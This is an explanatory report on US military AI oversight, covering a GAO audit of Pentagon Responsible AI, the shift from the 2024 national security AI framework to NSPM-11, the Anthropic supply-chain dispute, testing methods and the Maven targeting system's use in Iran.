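Even willing teams may struggle to complete one. A Marine Corps response to GAO's survey reported that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). A team there has the information but not the tool. An Air Force response reported that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. A team using such a model can download the template but has to leave much of it blank, like the agency in the previous example that could not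 find out how a free language model was trained.

### How GAO examines an AI system

GAO published its own method in 2021, in *An Accountability Framework for Federal Agencies and Other Entities*, after a forum with experts from government, industry and non-profit organisations. The framework has four principles:

- Governance: managers set clear goals, consult the people concerned and assign responsibility.
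- Data: the data are good enough and represent the intended use.
- Performance: the system produces results that serve the programme's aims.
- Monitoring: staff check that the system remains reliable and relevant over time.

Each principle has a set of key practices, and each practice comes with questions and procedures for auditors. One question is how the agency has documented where its data came from and everything staff have since done to them, such as adding labels. For the gearbox software, good evidence would be the data card, the workshops' logs and the code that engineers used to remove faulty recordings, not just an assurance that the agency knows where the data came from. Auditors could also ask the data engineer to explain a few of the removals.

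GAO used the framework to audit software that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) uses in its cybersecurity work to detect personal information. OrangeSlices AI's *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity* reports that DHS had fully implemented four of the 11 framework practices GAO checked and partly implemented five. It had not implemented the other two, which were documenting the sources of the data used to develop the software and assessing whether those data were reliable.

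A developer who doesn't know where the data came from can't tell which kinds of message are missing, so DHS had less reason to expect the software to handle new ones. The software might still have found personal information very accurately. GAO made eight recommendations to the department.

### The ten use cases

The Senate asked for the Pentagon audit in a report on the defence bill for fiscal year 2025. GAO worked on it from September 2024 to October 2026. It reviewed the department's guidance, spoke to officials and surveyed ten components about one specific use of AI each. These uses included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence.

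Bot Mutiny lists the ten components: five armed services (the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force), two intelligence agencies (the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency), two commands (Cyber Command and Special Operations Command) and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. They answered between 12 June and 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, which also gives these results:

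| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Steps to apply the governance tenet | All ten had taken at least one |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up |
| Requirements for the use case that matched the tenets | Four said there were none |
| Operational risks | Six said their offices had identified some; four said they had not |
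| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven said it would happen; three didn't know |

Nearly all the components had an oversight body, at least on paper, but in four cases the system's requirements did not visibly reflect the tenets. Between four and seven cases, depending on how much the two groups overlap, either had this gap or lacked a clear answer on monitoring.

Some of these answers could have innocent explanations. A team might have written a strict requirement for missed targets under an older safety standard and not thought of it as "Responsible AI". An early-stage project might not have any detailed requirements yet. An auditor could check by reading the requirements documents for the substance of each tenet, whatever the team called it.

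The answers about monitoring are harder to excuse because, if the team had planned it, the person answering for the use case should have known or been able to ask. Seven of the ten had two months to answer the survey and gave a definite yes, but they were only promising what would happen after deployment. For the gearbox software, an auditor would want to know who compares warnings with workshop findings, how often, and how large a drop in detection would lead to new tests.

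The phrase "had not identified operational risks" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a team looked for risks and found none, or that it never looked. The first explanation is unlikely for a system that recognises targets, because even a good detector makes mistakes.

### A council that stopped meeting

The Pentagon set up the Responsible AI Working Council in May 2021 as a permanent group in which its components could work through shared problems. Bot Mutiny reports that CDAO officials acknowledged the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. They said other work had taken priority, including a generative AI toolkit and, according to EconoTimes, a government-wide effort on AI risk management.

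This explanation is plausible, and the toolkit may have helped project teams, but writing guidance didn't replace the council's work. Officials from four components said collaboration would have helped with problems they had during the gap. Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating work under the 2022 plan. Air Force officials were building their own governance structure and found it hard to learn what other components were doing. The council was the obvious place for them to find out whether another component, such as the Navy, had already solved a problem they faced.

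The survey took place almost entirely during the gap, so it measured the programme at a weak point, and some components may have improved since. But when the audit came out, the council had been running again for more than a year and still had no charter setting out its roles, responsibilities or how often it should meet. Bot Mutiny quotes the auditors' conclusion that the council "is at risk of lapsing again".

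A charter would make another lapse easier to detect. If it required the council to meet every three months, an auditor could check the minutes and report a missed meeting as a failure. Because no frequency was required in 2025, nobody could say exactly when the council had broken a rule. Requiring meetings won't make them useful, so the charter should also require the council to record each problem, who will deal with it and by when.

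### Three people for ten posts

A 2023 memo authorised ten Responsible AI posts at CDAO, including one for an AI ethicist. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) and the two other press accounts report that the office had filled three of the ten posts by February 2026. CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies or add staff during a restructuring. In August 2025 the department had moved CDAO under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. The head of CDAO had previously reported directly to the deputy secretary.

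In the same month as the staffing count, the department had a reported 378 AI use cases. The components are responsible for their own projects, so the Pentagon never asked its three central staff to review them all, which three people could not have done. The central staff write guidance, answer questions and spot problems that several components share. A small central team may be enough if the components have their own experts. Components without experts get less help with the work they find hardest while seven central posts are empty.

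CDAO's records also showed 29 of the 64 lines of effort (45 per cent) as unfinished in April 2026, nearly four years after the plan. The lines differ greatly in size, from appointing a lead, which can take one letter, to training a workforce, which takes years. The department also organised them by tenet rather than by principle, so the total doesn't show how much work remains on any one principle, such as traceability. A more useful record would list each line's products and how many projects use them, because a finished template doesn't help a team that can't open it on a classified network.

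### Agreement by email

GAO recommended to the Secretary of Defense that CDAO issue a charter for the council and address the Responsible AI Division's need for staff. The department agreed with both recommendations in an email. Both remained open in late October 2026, and EconoTimes reports no completion date.

GAO can't force a department to act on its recommendations. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce, which were still open in May 2026. Congress can write such an order into law or attach conditions to funding, so this suggestion could have more effect than the department's email.

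GAO's earlier recommendations have a mixed record. The Pentagon agreed to all seven in a 2022 GAO report on AI strategy, inventories and collaboration. One was about keeping the AI strategy up to date. The department issued a new strategy in November 2023 and, in March 2024, guidance with a process for reviewing it every year. GAO accepted that this met the recommendation.

Progress on staffing has been slower. GAO had recommended that the Pentagon set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce, and the department partly agreed. In August 2024 it planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026, but said it needed more money to carry out the recommendation in full. By September 2025 it had sent GAO no further information. Until the department knows which of its employees work on AI, it will find it hard to show how many more it needs.

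The new recommendations also differ in difficulty. One competent official could draft a charter in a few weeks, but filling seven posts takes money, candidates and a decision about where the division belongs after the restructuring. A January 2026 strategy also changed what the Pentagon expects of the programme by redefining Responsible AI.

### What ten chosen cases can show

GAO describes the survey as nongeneralizable, so its results can't support estimates of rates across the whole department. Each component reported on only one use case, however many it had. Components with good records may also have found it easier to answer.

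Ten cases would be too few for a reliable estimate even if they had been picked at random. Four of the ten, or 40 per cent, lacked matching requirements, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. Any claim that about 150 of the 378 Pentagon systems lack such requirements, based on that 40 per cent, would therefore be a guess.

The total of 378 is uncertain too. CDAO officials were still asking for more data and thought the real number was probably higher. The total also counts uses rather than products, so an image detector that analysts and pilots use for different purposes could count twice. Still, the figure gives outsiders some idea of scale, which the British ministry's report on its first year of JSP 936 did not.

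The survey is much stronger evidence against a universal claim. The four exceptions it found would disprove a claim that every Pentagon AI project had requirements based on the tenets. It also identified specific obstacles, such as the tools missing from classified networks. CDAO can investigate that problem without knowing what percentage of projects it affects.

Auditors could estimate the missing rates from a random sample. By reading the files for 77 of the 378 use cases, they could estimate the share of cases without matching requirements to within about ten percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. That is still a lot of files, and many of them are classified. Auditors could draw the sample from the list CDAO already has, noting that it leaves out unreported cases.

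### Auditing a programme and auditing a system

The October audit mainly examined the department's governance, specifically whether it had a working council, enough staff and a plan it was carrying out. GAO has used other methods elsewhere, and each produces evidence about a different thing.

| Audit | What GAO examined | A finding | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, October 2026 | A programme, with a survey about ten use cases | The council had no charter | Whether any one system works |
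| Four agencies, 2026 | 13 AI purchases | The agencies weren't systematically collecting lessons from purchases | Whether the products perform well in service |
| DHS cybersecurity | Practices around one system | DHS had not documented its data sources | How often the software misses personal information |

To review the purchases, GAO chose agencies partly for the maturity of their AI buying, read their policies and interviewed senior officials. These in-depth reviews could show how a particular contract had gone wrong, but their detail limited the auditors to 13 purchases at four agencies, including the Pentagon.

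A programme audit is the right way to find causes that affect many projects. If 30 teams each fail to document a supplier's data, examining them one by one would produce 30 similar reports. An audit of the programme might find that CDAO had never given the teams standard contract language, which CDAO listed among the toolkit's planned additions. Providing that language could help all 30 teams.

But a weak programme can contain good systems. An Army team might test its gearbox software thoroughly without ever hearing of the council. A strong programme can also contain a detector that misses one vehicle in seven at dusk. Only someone who had tested the detector, or read an honest report of the tests, would know about the flaw.

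The DoD Office of Inspector General has also started with the programme rather than with AI products. Its evaluation of CDAO found that the department needed to act to ensure effective governance of AI. The Inspector General then limited the work to strategy and policy, and said a later evaluation of how CDAO buys and develops AI products would be considered. This order makes sense because an auditor needs settled criteria before failing a product against them, but it also means that the Pentagon can field AI for years before an independent auditor looks at a product.

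Auditors could combine the two approaches without testing everything. After reading the 77 files, they could choose the five systems whose errors would do the most harm and ask cleared testers to rerun the main trials on new data. Matching results would give some reason to trust the rest of the paperwork. If three of the five did much worse than the results recorded in their files, a charter and seven new staff might not fix the problem.

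## American rules for national security AI from 2024 to 2026

GAO surveyed the Pentagon's components in the summer of 2025, when President Biden's rules for national security AI were still formally in force. By the time GAO reported in October 2026, President Trump had replaced those rules. Biden's rules gave agencies a detailed list of steps to take before using a risky system. Trump told agencies to adopt AI faster and left most of the detail to later documents.

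### What the October 2024 framework prohibited

The Biden administration's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* carried out part of NSM-25, a presidential memorandum. It covered AI in national security systems, which are mainly the computer systems agencies use for intelligence, military command and weapons. A separate Pentagon directive continued to govern AI in autonomous weapons.

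The framework prohibited agencies from using AI with the intent or purpose to do any of nine things:

- profile or track people solely because they exercised legal rights such as free speech
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of traits such as race, sex or religion
- infer someone's emotions, without a lawful and justified reason such as the health of consenting staff
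- infer traits such as religion or political identity from biometric data alone
- estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and trained human oversight
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status
- circulate intelligence reports based solely on AI without warning the reader
- take humans out of actions critical to a president's decisions on using nuclear weapons

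Some of these rules added little. The ban on using AI to unlawfully suppress speech, for example, covered conduct that was already illegal. The rule on casualty estimates added more, because an auditor could ask for the test results and the names of the trained staff, and report a breach if the agency had neither.

The words "intent or purpose" made other prohibitions harder to enforce. Suppose software that flags messages about planned attacks also flags many from peaceful protesters. If nobody intended this, the agency would not have broken the first prohibition, although it might have broken a separate rule on harmful bias.

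The framework placed high-impact uses below prohibited ones. A use was high-impact if AI output was a principal basis for a decision that could seriously threaten safety, privacy, civil rights or national security. The framework presumed seven listed activities to be high-impact, including tracking people in real time by biometrics alone for military or police action, and classifying someone as a suspected terrorist. The presumption applied whenever AI "significantly influences" one of the listed outcomes. This is easier to show than that AI was a principal basis for a decision, because an agency could argue that the principal basis was its analysts' own judgement.

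### Practices, waivers and inventories

Agencies had 180 days to start following minimum practices for high-impact AI. They had to compare the system's benefits and risks, check that it suited the task better than the alternatives, and assess the data. If a supplier withheld its training data, the agency had to obtain an adequate description of the data. The agency then had to test the system in a realistic context and, where practicable, have someone outside the development team evaluate it. It also had to check whether performance differed between demographic groups, train operators, guard against over-reliance and monitor the system in use. If testing didn't confirm that the system would work as intended, the agency was not supposed to use it.

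Only an agency's Chief AI Officer could waive any of these practices for a particular system. The officer could grant a waiver for up to a year and renew it, but had to explain in writing why the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, unacceptably impede critical operations, or gravely damage national security. The officer also had to keep a central list of waivers and report each one to the department head and the President's national security adviser within three days. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had to publish the number of waivers every year.

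Each agency had to send the national security adviser an annual inventory of its high-impact AI uses, including those with waivers. Privacy and civil liberties officials, or their equivalents, had to report on their oversight at least once a year and publish as much of each report as secrecy allowed.

| Clause | What an auditor could check | What remained a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Contracts, instructions to staff, search logs | Whether anyone had the prohibited intent |
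| High-impact uses | Whether known systems appeared in the inventory | Whether AI output was a "principal basis" for a decision |
| Realistic testing | Test plan, results, and a date before first use | How much testing was sufficient |
| Independent evaluation | The evaluator's job and report | Whether it was practicable |
| Waivers | Signature, reasons, three-day report, expiry date | Whether an obstacle to operations was "unacceptable" |
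| Operator training | Course records and exam results | Whether the training was appropriate |

An auditor would learn most by starting outside the inventory, because reading the inventory alone would not reveal systems that the agency had left out. For example, the auditor could pick ten AI products from the agency's purchase records and check whether each one is in the inventory.

The framework also gave the Chief AI Officer conflicting jobs. The officer was responsible for removing barriers to adoption, overseeing compliance and granting waivers, and could also carry out the independent evaluation. An officer who had promised the agency's director a new system by a set date would be a poor choice to evaluate it.

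### The Pentagon redefines Responsible AI

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth signed the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). "Department of War" is the Trump administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense. Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he did not estimate either risk.

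Hegseth set two conditions under the heading "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'". Models must not have "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers, and suppliers' usage policies must not restrict lawful military applications. He gave CDAO 90 days to produce benchmarks for a model's objectivity, and the department's head of acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

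The strategy doesn't repeal the five ethical principles of 2020, but CDAO has to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy. The new conditions cover much less than the principles do. For example, a model could answer truthfully and come with no restrictions but still miss half the vehicles in a drone's photographs.

Hegseth also changed how the department measures success. CDAO must track how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions ("mission impact"). Future funding will depend mainly on use and mission impact. CDAO could define mission impact to include errors. If it doesn't, a team could improve its numbers by persuading more people to use a bad product.

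A new Barrier Removal Board meets every month and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Hegseth lists test and evaluation among the things that can block progress. The board could therefore waive a testing rule that exists only in Pentagon policy, but not one Congress has written into law. Unlike the 2024 framework, the strategy doesn't require written reasons, an expiry date or a published count for these waivers, so an auditor would depend on whatever records the board chose to keep.

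### What testers can learn in 30 days

The Pentagon wants to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and Hegseth made this a primary criterion for buying them. Suppose an agency uses a commercial language model to flag messages about planned attacks, and analysts find about 50 relevant messages a month. The supplier has just released a new version.

| Evidence | Available within 30 days? |
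|---|---|
| Miss rate on old messages | Yes, if analysts have already labelled them. As with the vehicle detector, 299 relevant messages without a miss would support a 1 per cent limit |
| Messages that the old version caught and the new one misses | Yes, by running both versions on the same messages |
| Resistance to attack | Partly. A team can attack the model for two weeks, but a hostile intelligence service has much longer |
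| Analysts' performance with the new version | Partly. A short trial can't show whether they will grow careless after six months |
| Miss rate on new messages | No. It takes about six months for 299 relevant messages to arrive |
| Origin of the training data | Only if the supplier has records and agrees to share them |

The first of these tests is quick, but if analysts read only the messages the old version flagged, the labelled set won't include any that it missed. The test could then make both versions look better than they are, and it wouldn't reveal the kinds of messages that both miss. The agency would also need analysts to read a random sample of unflagged messages, preferably before the new version comes out.

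Rare failures are harder to find. If a serious fault would occur about once a year in one office, a 30-day trial there has only about an 8 per cent chance of revealing it. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the fault is rarer than that, testers need three years of use without seeing it. They could get this in 30 days by running the model in 37 offices at once, if the offices used it in similar ways and reported faults reliably. But the agency would then already have deployed the model widely.

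Testers won't get the full 30 days either, because the period starts when the supplier releases the model to the public. If security approval and installation on a classified network take 15 days, testers have only 15 left. The agency could ask for access before the public release and keep test messages ready for every new version. A longer trial may always finish after a newer version has come out, as a three-month trial would if the supplier released a version every two months.

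Agencies could also share some tests. In July 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, announced a platform called the AI Technology Evaluation. It will provide exclusive data for grading models in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). If developers can't train on those data, it will be harder to prepare a model for the test. An agency would still need tests on its own messages.

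### The dispute with Anthropic

The demand for "any lawful use" led to a dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives these dates from a court opinion:

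- 24 February 2026: Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept "all lawful uses" by 27 February.
- 26 February: Anthropic refused.
- 3 March: Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk.
- 6 March: the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Two courts then reached opposite results in separate cases. In late August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the designation was unlawful. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she found the Pentagon's continued pursuit of work with Anthropic after the designation inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion of Claude under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases.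 The majority held that balancing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to an October report (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

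The Pentagon's supporters argue that armed forces can't base their plans on a supplier that may object to a lawful mission. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses because this creates uncertainty for operations.

Part of Anthropic's case, as the judge summarised it in March in the *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, was that Claude was not ready for safe use in either of the two ways, for weapons or for surveillance. Testers could examine much of the claim about weapons, for instance by measuring how often Claude misidentifies targets in realistic trials. The claim about surveillance would be harder to settle by testing, because a more accurate system could intrude on more people.

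A use can be lawful even if the software is bad at it. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the government alone must judge whether a model is fit for each purpose, though the supplier often knows more about how the model fails. A contract could remove the supplier's veto and still require the supplier to disclose every known weakness relevant to a planned use.

### The four pillars of NSPM-11

Trump signed a new memorandum on 5 June 2026, while the dispute was still in the courts. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has four pillars:

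- Adoption: agencies must find uses for AI, remove unnecessary barriers and give staff the most advanced models without delay.
- Adaptation: they should adapt commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and build their own where security or the mission requires it.
- Assurance: they must assure that AI is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and make sure that no company or adversary can disable it, degrade it or secretly change it.
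- Accountability: they must not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable.

The memorandum defines the four properties in the assurance pillar. For the software that flags messages, testers could check them as follows.

| Property | Meaning in NSPM-11 | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Works as required, without failure, in given conditions | Run it on labelled messages of the usual kind |
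| Robust | Keeps up a level of performance in varied conditions, including unintended ones | Add slang, spelling mistakes and an unfamiliar dialect |
| Steerable | People can shape its internal behaviour towards set objectives | Tell it to stop flagging one kind of message and count how often it obeys |
| Controllable | People can monitor it and correct it | Plant a fault, then time how long staff take to notice and repair it |

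These definitions are clearer than many official principles, but they have no thresholds. The words "designed to be" are also weak, since a design document could show that engineers intended to build a reliable system but not that they succeeded. The memorandum separately calls for "rigorous" testing, which should provide that missing evidence if the agencies define "rigorous" well.

The clause against outside interference is easier to audit. If the model runs on the agency's own computers, an auditor can disconnect them from the supplier's network and see whether the model still works. The auditor can also compare the model file with the approved copy to detect changes. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier can still switch it off, though doing so would breach the contract. The clause could also delay repairs, because a supplier that finds a dangerous flaw can't withdraw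 the faulty version until the government approves. The same restriction protects an agency from losing the software in the middle of an operation.

### What replaced the old rules

The Trump White House rescinded NSM-25 and its "associated guidance" with immediate effect. It didn't name the 2024 framework, but that framework's purpose was to carry out NSM-25, so the rescission almost certainly covers it too.

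| Subject | October 2024 framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | Nine prohibited uses | No censorship, ideological bias, or unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| Risky uses | A definition and seven presumed examples | No separate category |
| Testing | Realistic tests before use; independent evaluation where practicable | "Rigorous" testing, with standard methods to follow |
| Records | Annual inventory of high-impact uses | Reporting requirements to follow |
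| Exceptions | Waivers of safety practices for up to a year, renewable | Waivers to keep working with a barred supplier for up to a year |
| Who answers | Chief AI Officer, governance board and oversight officials | Commanders, directors and agency heads |
| Public reporting | Number of waivers; oversight reports where possible | None required in the memorandum |

Two former officials, Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, are fairly favourable to the memo in their separate essays in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz, who worked on military technology policy at the Pentagon, sees more continuity than change because both presidents held humans responsible for what AI does. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) instead describes a decisive move from cautious governance to speed.

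Horowitz is right about the stated values, but the duties an auditor could check changed a great deal. In May 2026 an auditor could have reported an agency for a missing inventory or an expired waiver, but in July the auditor could rely only on whatever internal rules the agency still had. Trump ordered the agencies to fill the gap by set dates.

| Due in 2026 | Who | What |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Secretary of War | An updated directive on autonomous weapons |
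| 3 September | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director | A policy for governing AI in national security systems |
| 3 September | Nobody named | A classified annex |
| 3 September | The President's science and technology assistant and the budget director | A plan for computing power, including an AI test range |
| 3 October | Secretary of War, Director of National Intelligence and heads of agencies with intelligence units | Faster buying from several suppliers |
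| 3 October | Secretary of War, Director of National Intelligence and director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | A strategy for AI risk management and assurance |
| 3 October | Secretary of War, through the NSA director, and the Director of National Intelligence | Standard testing methods |

The Pentagon does not appear to have published the updated weapons directive by early December, three months after the deadline. The agencies may have delivered the assurance strategy and the testing methods on time without the public seeing either, because White House officials must review both before publication and some of the methods may stay classified. An auditor with security clearance could check by asking for dated copies.

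### Ending contracts

Under NSPM-11, the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and other agency heads must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The rule also covers subcontractors. An agency head may grant an exception of up to a year for reasons such as an urgent operation or testing, and must report it to the White House within 30 days.

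Horowitz calls the dispute with Anthropic the "obvious subtext" of the provisions on contracts. In a note to clients, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn the four pillars into contract requirements. An auditor could easily check whether an exception has a date and a report, but would find it much harder to check whether an agency should have ended a contract, because Trump didn't say how many incidents make a pattern or who decides. A supplier can't tell whether it would lose all its government work for refusing two risky uses in two years.

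The rule could also discourage companies from being candid about their models' limits. Suppose a company tells one agency that its model isn't reliable enough to choose targets, and later tells another agency the same thing about a newer model. Both warnings would help a risk owner. But if the company fears that officials will treat the warnings as obstruction, it may put them in a footnote or leave them out.

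### Testing for truth and neutrality

Trump had already added two principles for language models in a July 2025 order on "woke AI". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, value historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires it to be nonpartisan and not to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". The order's example of such a dogma is DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

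On 20 October 2026 a senior Pentagon procurement official, John Tenaglia, told buyers how to apply the principles. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates buyers can adapt: a memo for choosing what information to request, instructions to bidders, and contract wording. Buyers must get enough information to decide whether a model complies, though how much is available will depend on how close the seller is to the original developer.

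A developer's documents can describe the model's training instructions, but they can't show how truthfully it answers. Testers could measure that by asking 400 factual questions with well-established answers. If the model got 380 right, its accuracy on similar questions would probably be between 92 and 97 per cent. Testers should also ask questions that nobody can answer from the available evidence and count how often the model says it can't answer. They need both sets because a model that answered "I'm not certain" to everything would get a perfect score on the unanswerable questions but fail the factual ones.

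Choosing the questions is harder than scoring the answers. A model that knows the date of every Civil War battle may still invent details about a foreign air-defence system, so most questions for a defence model should come from the work staff will give it.

Testers could check neutrality with pairs of prompts that differ only in their politics. They might ask the model for the best case for a tax cut and then for a tax rise, or ask it to assess the same speech with a Republican's name on it and then a Democrat's. Reviewers with different politics could score the answers without seeing which prompt produced which. A consistent gap between the two sides' scores would suggest bias.

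This test can't show that a developer intentionally built in the bias, which is what the order prohibits. The bias might have come from the mix of websites in the training data. To establish intent, an auditor would need the developer's instructions to its trainers, its rules for rating answers and perhaps its internal messages. A seller that only repackages another company's model may have none of these.

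The two principles can also conflict. If the evidence strongly favours one side of a political argument, a truthful answer will favour that side too, and reviewers who expect balance may mark it down. Testers should therefore separate questions of fact from questions of value, and publish the reference answers where they can. Otherwise, whoever writes those answers will decide what counts as neutral. Even if a model passed both tests, testers would know little about whether it can recognise a message about a planned attack.

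### The argument over speed

Hegseth argues that delay is itself dangerous. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying that barriers to data sharing, testing and contracting "are now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, his under secretary for research, has said the department has historically deployed too little AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) refers to "surging demand" for AI from the people who would use it.

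Delaying an update to the message software can do harm. Suppose the old version misses 10 per cent of the 50 relevant messages each month and the new one misses 4 per cent. If testing takes six months, analysts will miss 18 messages that the new version would have found. A safety rule that covers only the risk of the new system leaves out those missed messages.

The old rules also overlapped. One set governed AI in national security systems and another covered the rest of the federal government. The 2024 framework also encouraged agencies to draw on practices from eight other kinds of guidance and standards. In NSPM-11, Trump asked that the new policy match the civilian rules as far as appropriate. Hegseth wants offices to accept each other's security approvals instead of repeating them. This is the strongest argument for speed, because it can save months without discarding evidence. Sharing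 approvals works only if the second office uses the system the same way as the first.

Civil liberties groups doubt that the safeguards will have much effect. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. Horowitz thinks the text could work but questions whether people will trust this administration to implement it.

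Another objection is practical. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, praises the memorandum's assurance standard but writes that "a standard is only as good as the means to verify it". He wants Congress to put the assurance rules into law and to fund staff, computing power and independent evaluation. Trump told several officials to write strategies and methods, but he did not name a single office to check whether a particular system meets them, require the checkers to be independent, or direct new money to the work. The test range and reliability research depend on funds being available, and CDAO had filled only three of its ten Responsible AI posts.

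An agency can sometimes avoid choosing between speed and testing by running the old and new versions side by side. Analysts would read every message that either version flagged, so they would miss only those that both missed. If the new version missed 20 per cent of relevant messages in real use, the old one would still catch many of them, and staff would see the difference within a few months. In the meantime, the agency would need enough analysts to read the extra messages, as well as the software.

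## Targeting software and the Pentagon's acquisition rules

When the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude was part of the software used to help choose targets in Iran. The data company Palantir builds that software, the Maven Smart System, which is the US armed forces' main tool for finding targets and planning strikes. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone video. By September 2026 every US combatant command was using it, and the Pentagon was extending it to supply chains and budgets, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

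### From sensor to strike

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the process from public demonstrations and unpublished Palantir documents.

1. Collection: Maven gathers drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.
2. Detection: computer-vision models put a yellow box around each possible target, and analysts review the labels.
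3. Selection: a user picks a target on the map.
4. Matching: Maven ranks the aircraft or other forces that could strike it, using time, distance and fuel.
5. Order: the user chooses one and orders the strike.
6. Assessment: the user watches the effects through the same sensors.

Alongside these steps, the language model answers questions in ordinary language, looks for patterns in thousands of detections and suggests courses of action. Klare (2026) adds in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can ask for lists of targets by type, such as radar stations, ranked by importance. After an attack, the system can read the damage reports and produce a new list.

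RTÉ reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. The software still influences those decisions, because its ranking affects which targets people look at first. A reviewer can reject a target on the list but may not notice a mistake in the record behind it.

### The published figures for Iran

The campaign began on 28 February 2026. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says that Central Command used Claude and Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, a figure it takes from the Washington Post. CSIS says instead that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help. Reviewers may have rejected some of the targets if the software only proposed them, but if US forces struck 1,000, somebody had to approve at least that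 many.

The other common figure, 13,000 strikes in 38 days, comes from the US government. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, gave it at a conference. The White House had published a similar count on 8 April. Both counted targets, and one target may need several strikes. Klare reports that the White House total included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. Together these make up less than 40 per cent of the total.

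In a June court filing, Stanley said US forces had used Grok, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to help send more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in the first four days, according to C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026). The figures are consistent and imply about 1,000 targets on the first day, 330 a day for the next three days and 320 a day after that. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks.

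The accounts are less clear about which language model did what. Forces may have used Claude and Grok for different tasks, so an auditor investigating one strike would need to know which model and version contributed to it. The totals don't show how many of Maven's suggestions were wrong, or how many targets analysts would have missed without it.

### What evidence is public

Most of the public evidence is about speed. CSIS quotes an assessment of Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but the result it quotes doesn't include an error rate.

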